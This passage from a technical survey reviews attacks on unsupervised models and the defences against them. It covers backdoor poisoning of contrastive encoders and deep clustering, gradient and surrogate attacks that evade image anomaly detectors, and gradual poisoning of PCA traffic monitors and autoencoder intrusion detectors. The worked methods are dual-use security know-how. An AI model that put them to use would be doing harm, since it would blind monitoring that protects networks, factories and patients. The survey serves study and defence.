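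If the encoder is public, an attacker can also download it and study its weaknesses in private, without having to send the operator half a million images.

### Why a network learns a trigger without labels

A supervised backdoor typically relies on wrong labels to connect the trigger to a class. Deep clustering has no labels to corrupt, but contrastive training can create the connection by itself.

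Suppose an attacker pastes the same small coloured square onto some of the cat photographs in a training set. If the square is still recognisable after cropping and recolouring, it appears in both views of each of these photographs. Detecting the square helps the network match the two views and is easier than detecting a cat. Because the square appears only with cats, the network also learns to associate it with them. The clustering loss strengthens this association by rewarding the network for consistently placing images with the square in the same cluster.

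The contrastive loss also has an opposing effect, because it pushes different images apart while the square makes different cats look alike. This effect is small if the square is rare. If 1% of the training images have the square, a batch of 256 contains two or three of them, and the square still distinguishes each one from more than 250 others.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues tested this explanation on encoders that learn from unlabelled images. They put a trigger on half the images in one category, 0.5% of the dataset, and trained an encoder with MoCo v2, a contrastive method. They then trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, using clean labelled images. When they added the trigger to test images from all categories, the classifier wrongly put an average of 461 of them in the target category, compared with 23 for an unpoisoned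 encoder. When they let the trigger appear in only one of the two views during training, the number fell to 52. Two older methods that don't compare views were hardly affected, although their encoders were also much less accurate.

The attacker's choice of images mattered too. When Saha and colleagues put the trigger on a random 5% of all images, ten times as many, accuracy on triggered images was only about 5 points lower than with an unpoisoned encoder. The trigger, a square, then appeared equally often with cats, ships and lorries, so it did not indicate any one of them.

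### A backdoor in the clusters

Zhou and colleagues, in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, applied the idea to clustering itself. They made each trigger by enlarging a random 4 × 4 grid of coloured pixels, usually to 50 × 50 pixels. Each class got its own trigger, which they pasted at random positions on some of that class's training images. After training CC on the poisoned data, they tested it on images with a mismatched trigger, such as a cat with the ship trigger.

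The table shows percent accuracy, first on clean images and then on triggered images. ImageNet-10 and STL-10 each contain ten classes of objects and animals, and ImageNet-Dogs contains 15 breeds of dog.

| Share of training images poisoned | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.5 → 89.0 | 36.6 → 36.5 | 74.8 → 74.5 |
| 5% | 88.9 → 86.8 | 40.5 → 16.7 | 78.7 → 9.3 |
| 10% | 88.4 → 73.3 | 25.1 → 10.1 | 76.5 → 10.4 |
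| 15% | 88.8 → 61.8 | 37.2 → 9.6 | 75.1 → 9.6 |
| 20% | 90.2 → 58.4 | 35.1 → 7.2 | 74.5 → 8.4 |

The patches hardly affect an unpoisoned model (top row), so the damage in the other rows comes from what the network learned during training. On clean images, the poisoned models did about as well as the unpoisoned ones, except on ImageNet-Dogs at 10%.

The STL-10 results, which look like complete failure, probably overstate the damage to the grouping. With ten classes of equal size, the best match between clusters and classes always gets at least 10% of images right, yet three of the STL-10 figures are lower. Zhou and colleagues therefore probably matched clusters to classes on clean images and kept that match for the triggered ones. If the attack moved all the cats into the dog cluster and all the dogs into the cat cluster, this method would count every cat and dog as wrong, even though each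 species would still be grouped together.

NMI and ARI do not depend on such a match. At 10% poisoning, NMI on STL-10 fell from 68.5 to 43.6 out of 100, and ARI fell from 61.6 to 17.6. The damage was serious, but some of the original grouping survived. The low accuracy is still the relevant figure for an operator who has named the clusters and routes each new image by its cluster's name.

The same poisoning worked on three other contrastive models trained on ImageNet-10. With 10% of the images poisoned, accuracy on triggered images was 28.8% for VTCC, 65.6% for SACC and 70.9% for PCLC, while unpoisoned versions of all three scored about 90%. The attacker doesn't need to know which of these models the operator will train, since the poisoned images are the same for all of them.

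### What the attacker would need

Poisoning 10% of ImageNet-10 means altering 1,300 of its 13,000 images. At 5%, accuracy on triggered images was about 2 points lower than on clean ones. An outsider could plausibly supply 10% of a small specialist collection, but hardly 10% of a billion photographs scraped from the web. Saha and colleagues needed to poison a much smaller share of the data to attack their encoders, though at 0.05% their attack had almost no effect.

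The patches are also easy to see. Zhou and colleagues tried four other kinds of trigger, including a faint blended image and a slight warping of the picture. With 10% of ImageNet-10 poisoned, these reduced accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points, compared with 15.1 for the standard patch. Patches of 40 × 40 and 60 × 60 pixels also did less damage than the 50 × 50 one, perhaps because random cropping and resizing weaken a small patch and a large one hides too much of the image. An attacker who can't test against a similar model might therefore choose a less effective trigger.

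The attacker has no labels under the threat model, but the experiments used the true classes to decide which images got which trigger. A real attacker could know these classes without the operator having any labels for training, since someone who uploads their own photographs of cats knows that they are cats. But the attacker must also guess which categories the clustering will find. The weak effect of randomly placed triggers on encoders suggests that a bad guess would make the attack much less effective.

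All of these experiments used photographs. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that slightly altering malware could make a deep clustering model group it with harmless files, but they did not test this, and the changes may stop the malware from working.

### Repairing a poisoned model

Many defences against supervised backdoors rely on the network learning poisoned samples differently from clean ones. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that these defences tend to fail on contrastive models, because the network learns the trigger and the ordinary features together. A later review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion.

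Distillation is a defense against backdoors that does not require finding the poisoned samples. The defender trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the existing network, the teacher, on clean images only. These images don't contain the trigger, so the student is unlikely to learn the backdoor. Saha and colleagues tested this on encoders trained with 1% of the data poisoned, using a set of clean images a quarter the size of the dataset. The average number of images wrongly assigned to the target category fell from 1,683 to 38, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 50.1% to 44.6%. With a clean set only 5% the size of the dataset, accuracy dropped to 32.1%.

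Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of this repair in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* Distillation reduced the share of triggered images that ended up in the attacker's chosen class from 80.87% to 27.51%, and lowered accuracy by 6.35%. They warn against starting the student from the poisoned encoder, because the student then inherits the backdoor. They got the best results by first training the student on a small set of clean data.

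Zhou and colleagues started the student from the poisoned model and used a clean model as the teacher. They trained the student for 50 rounds on hand-checked, unlabelled images equal to about 10% of the dataset. On triggered ImageNet-10 images, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 85.8%, compared with 89.0% for a model that was never poisoned. The remaining gap may come from the student's starting point, but they did not test a student that started from anything other than the poisoned model.

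This repair also assumes that the defender has a clean teacher model. If the teacher were about as good as the poisoned model, the defender could use it instead. The repair makes more sense if the teacher is weaker, for instance because it was trained only on the checked images.

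## Laboratory tests of evading anomaly scores

An attacker can fool a trained clustering network by altering an image until it lands in another cluster. To evade a trained anomaly detector, the attacker alters an input until its anomaly score no longer exceeds the threshold. If x is the input, δ is the change and s is the score, the attacker tries to:

minimise s(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε stands for how much the attacker can change without breaking the attack or drawing attention to it.

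Crossing a boundary between two labelled classes usually gives an attacker more options than evading an anomaly detector. Suppose a classifier gives label A to files smaller than 3.5 and label B to the rest. An attacker can get label A for a file of size 5 by shrinking it to any size below 3.5. The centre-based detector from the earlier example accepts only sizes from 9 to 11, so a file of size 20 must shrink to a size within that range.

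In the reverse attack, the attacker maximises s for a normal input to cause a false alarm.

### Pushing scores in both directions

The network monitor's normal traffic lies along a diagonal, and an observation (a, b) has an anomaly score of (a − b)²/2, so an attack at (3, 1) scores 2. The attacker follows the slope of the score downward by lowering a and raising b. If each value can change by up to 0.6, the attack moves to (2.4, 1.6) and its score falls to 0.32. A normal observation at (2, 2) scores 0, but raising a and lowering b by 0.6 moves it to (2.6, 1.4) and raises its score to 0.72. The detector now ranks the normal observation as more anomalous than the attack, and AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

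The image experiments below alter both normal and anomalous inputs in this way, so AUROC often drops far below 0.5, the value for random guessing. A real attacker may be able to alter only their own inputs. If only the attack's score changes in the example, it remains higher than the normal observation's score and AUROC stays at 1, but a detector with a score threshold of 0.5 would miss the attack. AUROC under a two-way attack also doesn't show whether it is easier to make anomalous inputs look normal or normal inputs look anomalous.

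The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers adapted from attacks on classifiers. Each step changes the input to:

x + y·α·sign(∇s(x))

The gradient ∇s(x) gives the slope of the score for each pixel or other feature, α is the step size, and y is +1 for a normal input and −1 for an anomaly. After each step, the attacker pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε. Many attackers begin from a random point within the limit. In the example, the slope at (2, 2) is zero, so an attacker who started there would never move.

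### Following the slope of reconstruction error

Because a linear autoencoder can match PCA, the diagonal example is already an attack on reconstruction error. For a deep autoencoder with encoder E and decoder D, the score is:

s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate the slope of this score through both parts. Each change to x also changes the reconstruction, so the attacker only needs to find an input that the network rebuilds accurately, even one that doesn't resemble normal data, like the observation at (10, 10) in the original PCA example.

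Early experiments on this attack used sensor data from industrial systems. More recently, *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) attacked ten existing detectors and its own, also called PatchGuard, on eight collections of product photographs and medical scans. It ran PGD for 1,000 steps, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On MVTec AD, a standard collection of photographs of products such as bottles, cables and screws, the AUROC of the reconstruction-based detector ReContrast fell from 0.995 to 0.000.

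The table shows average AUROC over the eight collections.

| Detector | Approach | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReContrast | Reconstruction | 0.939 | 0.043 |
| PatchCore | Nearest neighbours | 0.910 | 0.042 |
| SimpleNet | Training on artificially altered features | 0.938 | 0.040 |
| GLASS | Training on invented anomalies | 0.981 | 0.074 |
| RODEO | Invented anomalies and training on attacked images | 0.715 | 0.209 |
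| PatchGuard | The same, with a different network and different anomalies | 0.893 | 0.741 |

RODEO's average AUROC under attack combines scores above 0.6 on the two collections of head scans with scores no higher than 0.12 on the six collections of product photographs.

### A surrogate for nearest-neighbour scores

Nearest-neighbour detectors have no trained scoring network whose slope an attacker can follow. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studied a detector that needs only a few normal photographs of a product. The detector divides each photograph into 1,024 patches and uses DINOv2, an existing image network that the operator doesn't retrain, to turn each patch into 384 numbers. With four reference photographs, it stores 4,096 normal patches in a memory bank. It scores each patch of a new photograph by its distance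 to the closest stored patch. The photograph's overall score is the average of the highest 1% of its patch scores.

As the attacker alters the image, the closest stored patch can change, which abruptly changes the slope. For example, suppose a detector has stored files of sizes 3 and 9. An attacker following the slope would shrink a new file just below 6, because its nearest neighbour is at 3, but enlarge one just above 6, because its nearest neighbour is at 9. Khan and Krawczyk argue that these switches make the slope too noisy to guide PGD.

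Their solution, DistanceProbe, is a small neural network that acts as a smooth surrogate for the score. To build and use it, the attacker:

1. takes 50 normal photographs that are not among the detector's references;
2. measures the true distance d from each of their patches to the memory bank;
3. trains the surrogate to predict log(1 + d) from a patch's 384 numbers;
4. follows the slope of the predicted distance back through DINOv2 to the pixels.

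The attacker, who knows where the defect is, then uses PGD to raise the average predicted distance of the normal patches and lower that of the defective ones. The attacker then tests the altered photograph on the real detector.

On held-out patches, the predicted and true distances had a rank correlation above 0.85 for every product type. But the surrogate trains only on normal photographs, so it may be less accurate for the defective patches whose scores the attacker most wants to lower.

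The attack still reversed most of the rankings. The table shows AUROC with four reference photographs and the same limit of 8 steps per colour value. VisA and MPDD are two more collections of product photographs.

| Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with defence | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.975 | 0.258 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
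| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

Adding reference photographs did not protect the undefended detector. On MVTec AD, its AUROC under attack stayed between 0.21 and 0.26 with one, two, four or eight photographs.

Khan and Krawczyk describe this as the first attack framework for detectors with a memory bank. That seems inconsistent with the PatchGuard experiments, where Nafez and colleagues attacked PatchCore, another detector with a memory bank, and its AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 0.991 to 0.039. They describe their attack as following the slope of the detector's own score. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the detectors use different image networks and Khan and Krawczyk ran PGD for only 20 steps. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that a surrogate is necessary or that an AUROC of 0.258 is the worst an attacker could achieve.

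The defence has two parts. The first scores eight copies of each photograph, seven of them shifted by random amounts of up to half a patch, and takes the median score at each location. An attacker tunes the pixel changes to the grid of patches, so a shift disrupts them. The second is a small additional network, trained on clean and altered versions of the reference photographs to undo the attack's effect on each patch's 384 numbers. Most of the defence's ability to separate defective photographs from normal ones comes from this network. On MVTec AD, AUROC under attack was 0.784 with the network alone and 0.537 with the shifts alone. Using both gave a slightly lower AUROC than the network alone, 0.762, but located the defects much better.

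In the last column of the table, the attacker knows about the defence and averages the slope over ten random shifts per step. Khan and Krawczyk conclude that the defence holds. On MPDD, though, the AUROC under this attack was 0.554, which is close to guessing. On VisA, the adapted attack did slightly less damage than the ordinary one. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead, so this suggests the adapted attack could have been stronger.

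All these attackers have the image network, the detector's scores and the correct label for each photograph, and they can change individual pixels after the photograph is taken. Someone who can only scratch, paint or relight a product faces a harder problem, which Khan and Krawczyk leave to future work.

### Training against attacks without any anomalies

The standard way to harden a classifier is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer attacks the current network and then adjusts its weights θ to reduce the loss on the attacked inputs:

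minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), where the maximum is over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training on altered inputs works for a classifier because the training set contains every class. A network trained on altered images of cats and dogs, for example, learns to recognise both. An anomaly detector usually has only normal examples, so it can learn to give altered normal inputs a low score, but it isn't trained to give altered anomalies a high one. A network that scored every input 0 would do perfectly in this training without detecting any anomalies.

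In experiments by Nafez and colleagues, adversarial training raised PatchCore's AUROC on attacked MVTec AD images only from 0.039 to 0.143, and ReContrast's from 0.000 to 0.051. Both detectors also became less accurate on clean images.

PatchGuard creates artificial anomalies to fill the gap. An existing image classifier first highlights the part of a normal photograph that probably contains the product. PatchGuard then picks a point there, places a tilted rectangle around it and distorts only the area inside. The rectangle's sides are between 5% and 30% of the image's width and height. Because the location of the distortion is known, every patch can be labelled for training. Nafez and colleagues argue that useful anomalies must also stay close to normal images, since the network would learn little about small defects from unrelated pictures.

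The network then trains on normal photographs, invented anomalies and attacked versions of both. It is a vision transformer, which processes each patch of an image using information from other patches. An extra training term makes it use more of the other patches, so that the attacker can't rely on altering a few influential ones. On MVTec AD, this term raised PatchGuard's score on attacked images from 0.607 to 0.711 but lowered its score on clean images from 0.893 to 0.881.

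How PatchGuard generates synthetic anomalies mattered less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. GLASS also generates them, but after adversarial training it scored only 0.267 on attacked MVTec AD images. When Nafez and colleagues ran PatchGuard with GLASS's anomalies in place of its own, it scored 0.620. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the rest of PatchGuard, which trains a whole network on attacked pixels with a label for every patch, in effect turning anomaly detection into supervised classification with made-up labels.

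The protected detector is less accurate on clean MVTec AD images than PatchCore, which scored 0.991, so a factory that expects no attackers would catch more defects with PatchCore. The protection may also be weaker against defects that look nothing like the invented ones.

In Khan and Krawczyk's own tests on attacked MVTec AD images, their defended detector scored 0.762 with four reference photographs, and PatchGuard scored 0.683 with the full training set. The adapted attack cut their detector's score to 0.671, below PatchGuard's 0.683. PatchGuard also scored higher on VisA (0.758 against 0.618) and MPDD (0.706 against 0.594).

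Work on time series, such as sensor readings, uses similar ideas. *ARTA* (2026) trains an autoencoder together with a second network that looks for damaging changes to a few parts of the input. Training without this limit on the number of changes made the detector less accurate. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) seeks certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee for a defined range of changes. It defines that range with dynamic time warping, a distance measure that allows one series to run faster or slower than another.

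Invented anomalies can also turn out to be normal. Reversing a symmetrical wave, for instance, changes nothing. *Robust and Explainable Detector of Time Series Anomaly via Augmenting Multiclass Pseudo-Anomalies* (2025) deals with this by treating as normal any type of anomaly that the detector finds often in the test data. An attacker might be able to exploit that rule by sending the same type of anomaly many times.

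### Attacks aimed at something else

Some experiments measure how well an anomaly detector catches attacks on another system. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used anomaly detectors to protect medical prediction models, including one that predicts blood glucose for people with diabetes. The attacker raises a glucose sensor's readings, within plausible limits, so that the model predicts high glucose and the patient's app recommends too much insulin. The detector inspects each reading before the model receives it.

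Training a detector on patients whose glucose is often high can make a falsified high reading look normal. ROAST therefore simulates an attack on every patient, scores the impact by the squared change in the reading multiplied by a fixed weight, and groups patients by how that impact varies over time. It trains the detector only on the group with the lower impact. The training data also include attacked readings from that group, so that the detector doesn't learn too narrow a range of normal readings.

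Elnawawy and colleagues compared ROAST with training detectors on normal data from all patients. They measured recall, the share of attacks caught, on three datasets with three detectors: nearest neighbours, a one-class SVM and the neural network MAD-GAN. Against an attacker who could not see inside the prediction model, ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% in relative terms. The table shows the largest gain for each dataset.

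| Dataset | Prediction | Largest relative gain in recall | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | Blood glucose | 27.8% | Nearest neighbours |
| MIMIC | Death in hospital | 89.8% | One-class SVM |
| PhysioNet CinC | Sepsis | 3.13% | One-class SVM |

Much of the average comes from a single gain of 89.8%; the mean of the other eight combinations is about 7%. Against FGSM, a single-step attack that uses the model's gradients, the average gain was only 3.93%, and MAD-GAN did not improve at all. The nearest-neighbour detector gained 9.9% in recall against FGSM, but its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.60 to 0.39.

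The thresholds also make the results hard to apply. Elnawawy and colleagues configured most of the detectors as if half the training data were anomalous. This suits ROAST's training set, which has equal numbers of normal and attacked readings. But they kept the setting for the comparison detectors, which learned only from normal data. Those detectors would flag about half of their own training readings, which is too many false alarms for any hospital to work with.

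The attackers in these tests never try to lower the anomaly score. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a reading that misleads the prediction model and also scores as normal. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that this could reduce recall, particularly for neural detectors, because an attacker can use their gradients. Even without such an attacker, ROAST's average recall against PGD was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 for detectors trained on normal and attacked data from all patients.

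*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test with a similar gap. The attacker altered sensor readings to fool a detector that predicts each reading from equations describing the system, and this detector raised no more alarms than usual. A second detector, built on the general forecasting model TimesFM, caught the attack. The result shows the value of running two different detectors, but the attacker had tried to evade only the first. An attacker who expected TimesFM could also take its forecasts into account.

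### Local outlier factor and the one-class SVM

An attacker can evade the local outlier factor (LOF) by finding a sparse region, without getting close to normal data, because LOF measures a point's density relative to that of its neighbours. If LOF uses one neighbour, a file 3 units from a group whose members are 1 unit apart scores 3. If the members are also 3 units apart, the file scores 1, which is normal.

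The one-class SVM has a smooth score, so PGD can attack it directly. With the common Gaussian kernel, each training point's influence on the score fades rapidly with distance, so the score's slope is tiny far from the training data. PGD uses only the slope's direction, so a tiny slope hinders the attacker only if the computer rounds it to zero.

In Bhargava's experiments on both detectors, the attacker leaves their own input unchanged and instead lowers its score by poisoning the training data. Against LOF with 20 neighbours, a crude method adds 20 points around the input so that it looks like part of a dense group. A more careful method also uses normal points that are already nearby, and needed an average of only 7.6 added points.

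An attacker can exploit the one-class SVM's cap, ν, on the fraction of training points outside the boundary. With 100 training points and ν at 0.03, at most three can lie outside. If the attacker adds four points slightly further out than their target, the cap still allows only three outside, so the boundary has to move to include at least one of the new points, and usually the less extreme target too. With a Gaussian kernel, this method needed an average of 6.3 points, and a method that follows the slope of the target's score needed 4. Across all kernels, the slope-based attacker had to control an average of 0.76% of the data, compared with 1.4% for LOF.

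False alarms usually became rarer during these attacks because the detectors accepted more inputs of every kind. An operator who watched only for a rise in false alarms, as in the safeguard for centre-based detectors, would therefore not have noticed a problem.

Bhargava also tested whether poison built for one detector worked on another, using ten targets from each of nine datasets. The table gives the share of the 90 targets that the second detector accepted.

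| Poison built for | Tested on DBSCAN | Tested on LOF | Tested on one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | | 84% | 9% |
| LOF | 4% | | 21% |
| One-class SVM | 8% | 43% | |

Bhargava concludes that these attacks don't transfer, except from DBSCAN to LOF, and recommends combining different kinds of detector. The low figures support this for most pairs, but 43% is too high to dismiss. Poison built for LOF also worked against the one-class SVM for nine of the ten targets in the credit card data. An attacker who knows the operator runs two detectors can also add poison for both, which these tests did not cover.

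### Accidental contamination of image detectors

Defective items can also get into training data by accident. In *SoftPatch+*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note that up to 38.5% of the products on some production lines are defective, so an operator who trains on unchecked photographs will store some defects as normal. To measure the effect, they added randomly chosen defective photographs from MVTec AD to the training set until these made up 10% of it.

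When they removed those photographs from the test set, PatchCore's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.989 with clean training data to 0.984. When they kept the photographs in the test set and added slightly rotated or shifted copies to the training data, AUROC fell to 0.778, and for hazelnuts it fell from 0.998 to 0.406. The memory bank now contained close matches for the defects in the test set, so those defects scored as normal.

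Random contamination therefore mostly hides defects that resemble the stored ones. A deliberate attacker would instead add copies of the particular anomaly they planned to use later, and might need far fewer than 10% of the photographs. Neither AUROC figure measures that attack, because both average over many defects that nobody is trying to hide.

Wang and colleagues' detectors, SoftPatch and SoftPatch+, clean the memory bank before using it. SoftPatch compares patches from the same position in different photographs, calculates LOF with six neighbours, and deletes the 15% of patches with the highest scores. In the test where PatchCore fell to 0.778, SoftPatch scored 0.981. SoftPatch+, which combines LOF with a measure of distance from the average patch, scored 0.976.

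Like other cleaning methods, SoftPatch relies on bad points being sparse. An attacker could submit seven photographs with nearly the same defect in the same place. Each defective patch would have six close neighbours and a LOF of about 1, so SoftPatch would probably keep it. The distance measure in SoftPatch+ might catch the group if it looked very different from the average patch, but Wang and colleagues tested only random contamination.

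## Poisoning detectors that keep retraining

Cleaning a training set protects a detector only until it next learns from new data. If the detector retrains every week, an attacker can add a little poison each time, and each retraining makes slightly stronger poison look normal. Kloft and Laskov's bounds apply to this attack when the detector scores points by their distance from a mean. For PCA and autoencoders, the evidence comes from experiments, most of which use data recorded from a real network or from test plants.

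### How extra traffic rotates what PCA treats as normal

An internet backbone connects a few large sites. A flow is all the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another, and it may cross several links on the way. In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a detector that spots unusual flows from the total volume on each link. It uses PCA to learn how these volumes normally rise and fall together, and raises an alert when the residual, the part this pattern doesn't explain, is too large. The detector is typically meant to catch denial-of-service (DoS) attacks, which flood a victim with traffic.

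As in the earlier PCA example, suppose two links carry volumes of (1, 1) at quiet times, (2, 2) at average times and (3, 3) at busy times. The threshold is 2.5. An attacker plans a flood that adds 4 to the second link's volume. At an average time the volumes would be (2, 6), which is far from the diagonal and scores 8.

During the training week, the attacker sends harmless extra traffic (chaff) over the second link. They add 0 at quiet times, 1 at average times and 2 at busy times, so the detector records (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 5). The highest residual is 2, below the threshold of 2.5, so none of these points raises an alert. But the points lie on a steeper line, y = 2x − 1, and PCA fits that line as normal traffic when it retrains. The residual is now (y − 2x + 1)²/5. If the threshold is still 2.5, the flood at (2, 6) scores 1.8 and raises no alert. Ordinary traffic at (3, 3) scores 0.8,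 so the operator gets no false alarms to investigate.

If the attacker had sent the same total chaff at a steady rate of 1, the detector would have recorded (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). The line would have moved up without turning, and the flood would have scored 4.5 and raised an alert. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, so chaff works best when its rate rises and falls.

### Poisoned weeks on a research network

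Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tried this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using recordings from Abilene, the backbone of the US research network Internet2. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiments more fully. Abilene had 12 sites, and the recordings give the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes.

They added chaff to one recorded week, trained the detector on it, and inserted simulated floods into the following week. They tested one flood for each of the 144 flows in each five-minute interval, about 290,000 in all. The unpoisoned detector missed the fewest attacks in these two weeks.

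The main attacker controls the site where the flow enters the network and can see the traffic volume there. When the volume is above average, they add chaff, adding more the higher it gets. The unpoisoned detector missed 4% of floods. Chaff that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled this rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. The 2009 paper gives 28% for the same kind of attack.

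Attackers who knew nothing about the traffic and added chaff at random did less well. A hypothetical attacker who knew the volume on every link, including future volumes, raised the false negative rate to 38% with 10% more traffic and to about 90% with 30% more. Rubinstein and colleagues calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, this attacker should put all the chaff on the route of the planned flood rather than on a very large flow that dominates the traffic pattern. A less powerful attacker can also add chaff on that route.

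Changing the threshold would not have helped, because with 20% more traffic on the poisoned links, the detector performed close to chance at any threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues also report that keeping more PCA directions did not help.

An attacker with only a 28% chance of success can try again after a failure, according to the 2009 paper. But each failed attempt raises an alert, and an operator who has just seen two floods on the same route may be ready for a third.

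### Raising the level week by week

A large amount of chaff may itself trigger an alert, and the operator leaves out flagged data when retraining. The attacker can instead start with a little chaff and add more each week. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in a pot of water if the temperature rises slowly enough.

When traffic on the target links grew by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. At 15% a week, the chance was over 70%. The faster attack was riskier because the detector at first rejected a large share of the chaff. After about a month, the chaff that got through had distorted the detector so much that the rejection rate fell to about 5%, the same as for slower attacks.

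*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the advantage of gradual poisoning as much less chaff for a moderately longer attack. The size of the reduction depends on whether one counts the final level of chaff or the weekly increase. To reach 50% in a single week, the attacker needed about 18% more traffic. Growth of 5% a week, if it compounds, adds about 16% by the third week, which is a similar final level reached in smaller steps.

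Rubinstein and colleagues tested these slow attacks on artificial traffic. They had six months of Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much that PCA did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. They therefore generated weeks of traffic from daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional bursts, all fitted to one real week. They argue that this makes the result stronger, since PCA should do well on such regular traffic. It also means nobody knows how the 50% figure would change on a network where legitimate traffic shifts every week.

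Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, had already found PCA detectors hard to tune on traffic from the Abilene and Geant backbone networks. A red team that poisons a PCA detector should therefore first measure how often the detector fails without poisoning.

The same idea works against systems that filter out anomalies instead of reporting them. A network coordinate system, such as the one the file-sharing program Vuze used, gives each computer a position on a virtual map, so that the distance between two computers predicts the delay between them. Computers adjust their positions based on other computers' reports, and earlier defences discarded reports that looked like outliers. In a frog-boiling attack, malicious computers send reports that are only slightly wrong, and the errors add up. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues,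 2012; first presented in 2009) found this more disruptive than the attacks those defences had stopped, and concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure such systems.

### A version of PCA that ignores extremes

The defence in the 2009 paper, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces the variance in PCA with the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't change much. The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their median. For the volumes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the MAD is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.6. If chaff turns the 5 into 50, the MAD is still 1, but the standard deviation rises to 21.

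Ordinary PCA has an exact formula for the direction of greatest variance. No such formula exists for the MAD, so ANTIDOTE searches for a good direction by trial:

1. It centres the data on a kind of median instead of the mean.
2. It tries a range of angles between its current best direction and each link's direction, and keeps the angle with the largest MAD.
3. It repeats this over narrower ranges of angles.
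4. It removes the spread along the chosen direction from the data and starts again to find the next one.

ANTIDOTE also changes how the threshold is set. The original formula assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution, but the real ones included more extreme values. With the new directions, that formula put the threshold far too low. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extremes, and sets its centre and width from the median and the MAD so that poison has little effect on the threshold either.

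Rubinstein and colleagues report that, after poisoning, ANTIDOTE missed fewer floods than PCA, rejected more of the chaff and protected nearly every flow. Its advantage over PCA grew as the amount of chaff increased. On clean data, its error rates were almost the same as PCA's.

The defence assumes that most measurements are clean. The MAD can resist changes to just under half of the values. An attacker who adds chaff only when traffic is above average may well stay below that limit, but one who sends chaff all day can exceed it. ANTIDOTE would fail in the three-point example because the attacker changed two of the three points and all three lie exactly on the new line.

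### Poison that must pass the detector

Autoencoders are now commonly used for this work, and poisoning them is harder to analyse. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* (Madani and Vlajic, 2018) studies an attacker who gradually adds existing malicious samples to a network detector's training data. In an industrial plant, the attacker must construct the poisoned samples instead of reusing existing ones.

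Sensors in a water plant send readings to a controller, which opens valves and starts pumps. If a false reading shows a full tank as nearly empty, the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. An autoencoder trained on normal operation can catch the false reading because it doesn't fit the sensor's usual pattern or the readings from other sensors.

Three papers study how to poison a detector that keeps retraining: *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), and *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022). The attacker controls one sensor, for example by replacing it or tampering with its cable. The controller and the detector receive the same false value, whereas some earlier work on evasion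 let the attacker send a different value to each. The attacker also knows the detector's internal weights and when it retrains.

The detector rebuilds a short window of readings. It raises an alert only if the largest error across all sensors stays above the threshold for several moments in a row. The operator retrains it on recent data that raised no alert.

The poison therefore has to meet three conditions. It must not raise an alert itself, the retrained detector must accept the planned attack, and the retrained detector must still accept normal data. In the notation of the 2022 paper, the attacker looks for poison D_p that will:

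minimise L(X_a, w\*), where w\* minimises the training loss on D_tr ∪ D_p

Here X_a is the planned attack, D_tr is the existing training data, w\* stands for the weights after retraining, and L is the reconstruction error. The other two conditions limit which D_p the attacker may use.

The simpler of two search methods moves step by step from a normal signal towards the attack. Suppose a detector predicts a reading of 0, accepts anything within 0.2 of that, and moves its prediction halfway to each new reading it trains on. The attacker wants it to accept 0.8. They first try half the distance, 0.4, which would raise an alert, so they halve the step and try 0.2. The detector accepts this and, after retraining, predicts 0.1. It now accepts readings up to 0.3, and the same procedure finds that 0.275 will pass. The attacker continues until the detector accepts 0.8 or the steps become too small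 to matter.

The other method, back-gradient optimisation, computes which change to the poison would most reduce the error on the planned attack. The poison affects that error only through training, so the method runs the training steps in reverse and tracks how each one depended on the poison. If the result would raise an alert, the attacker goes back to the last version that raised no alert and takes a smaller step.

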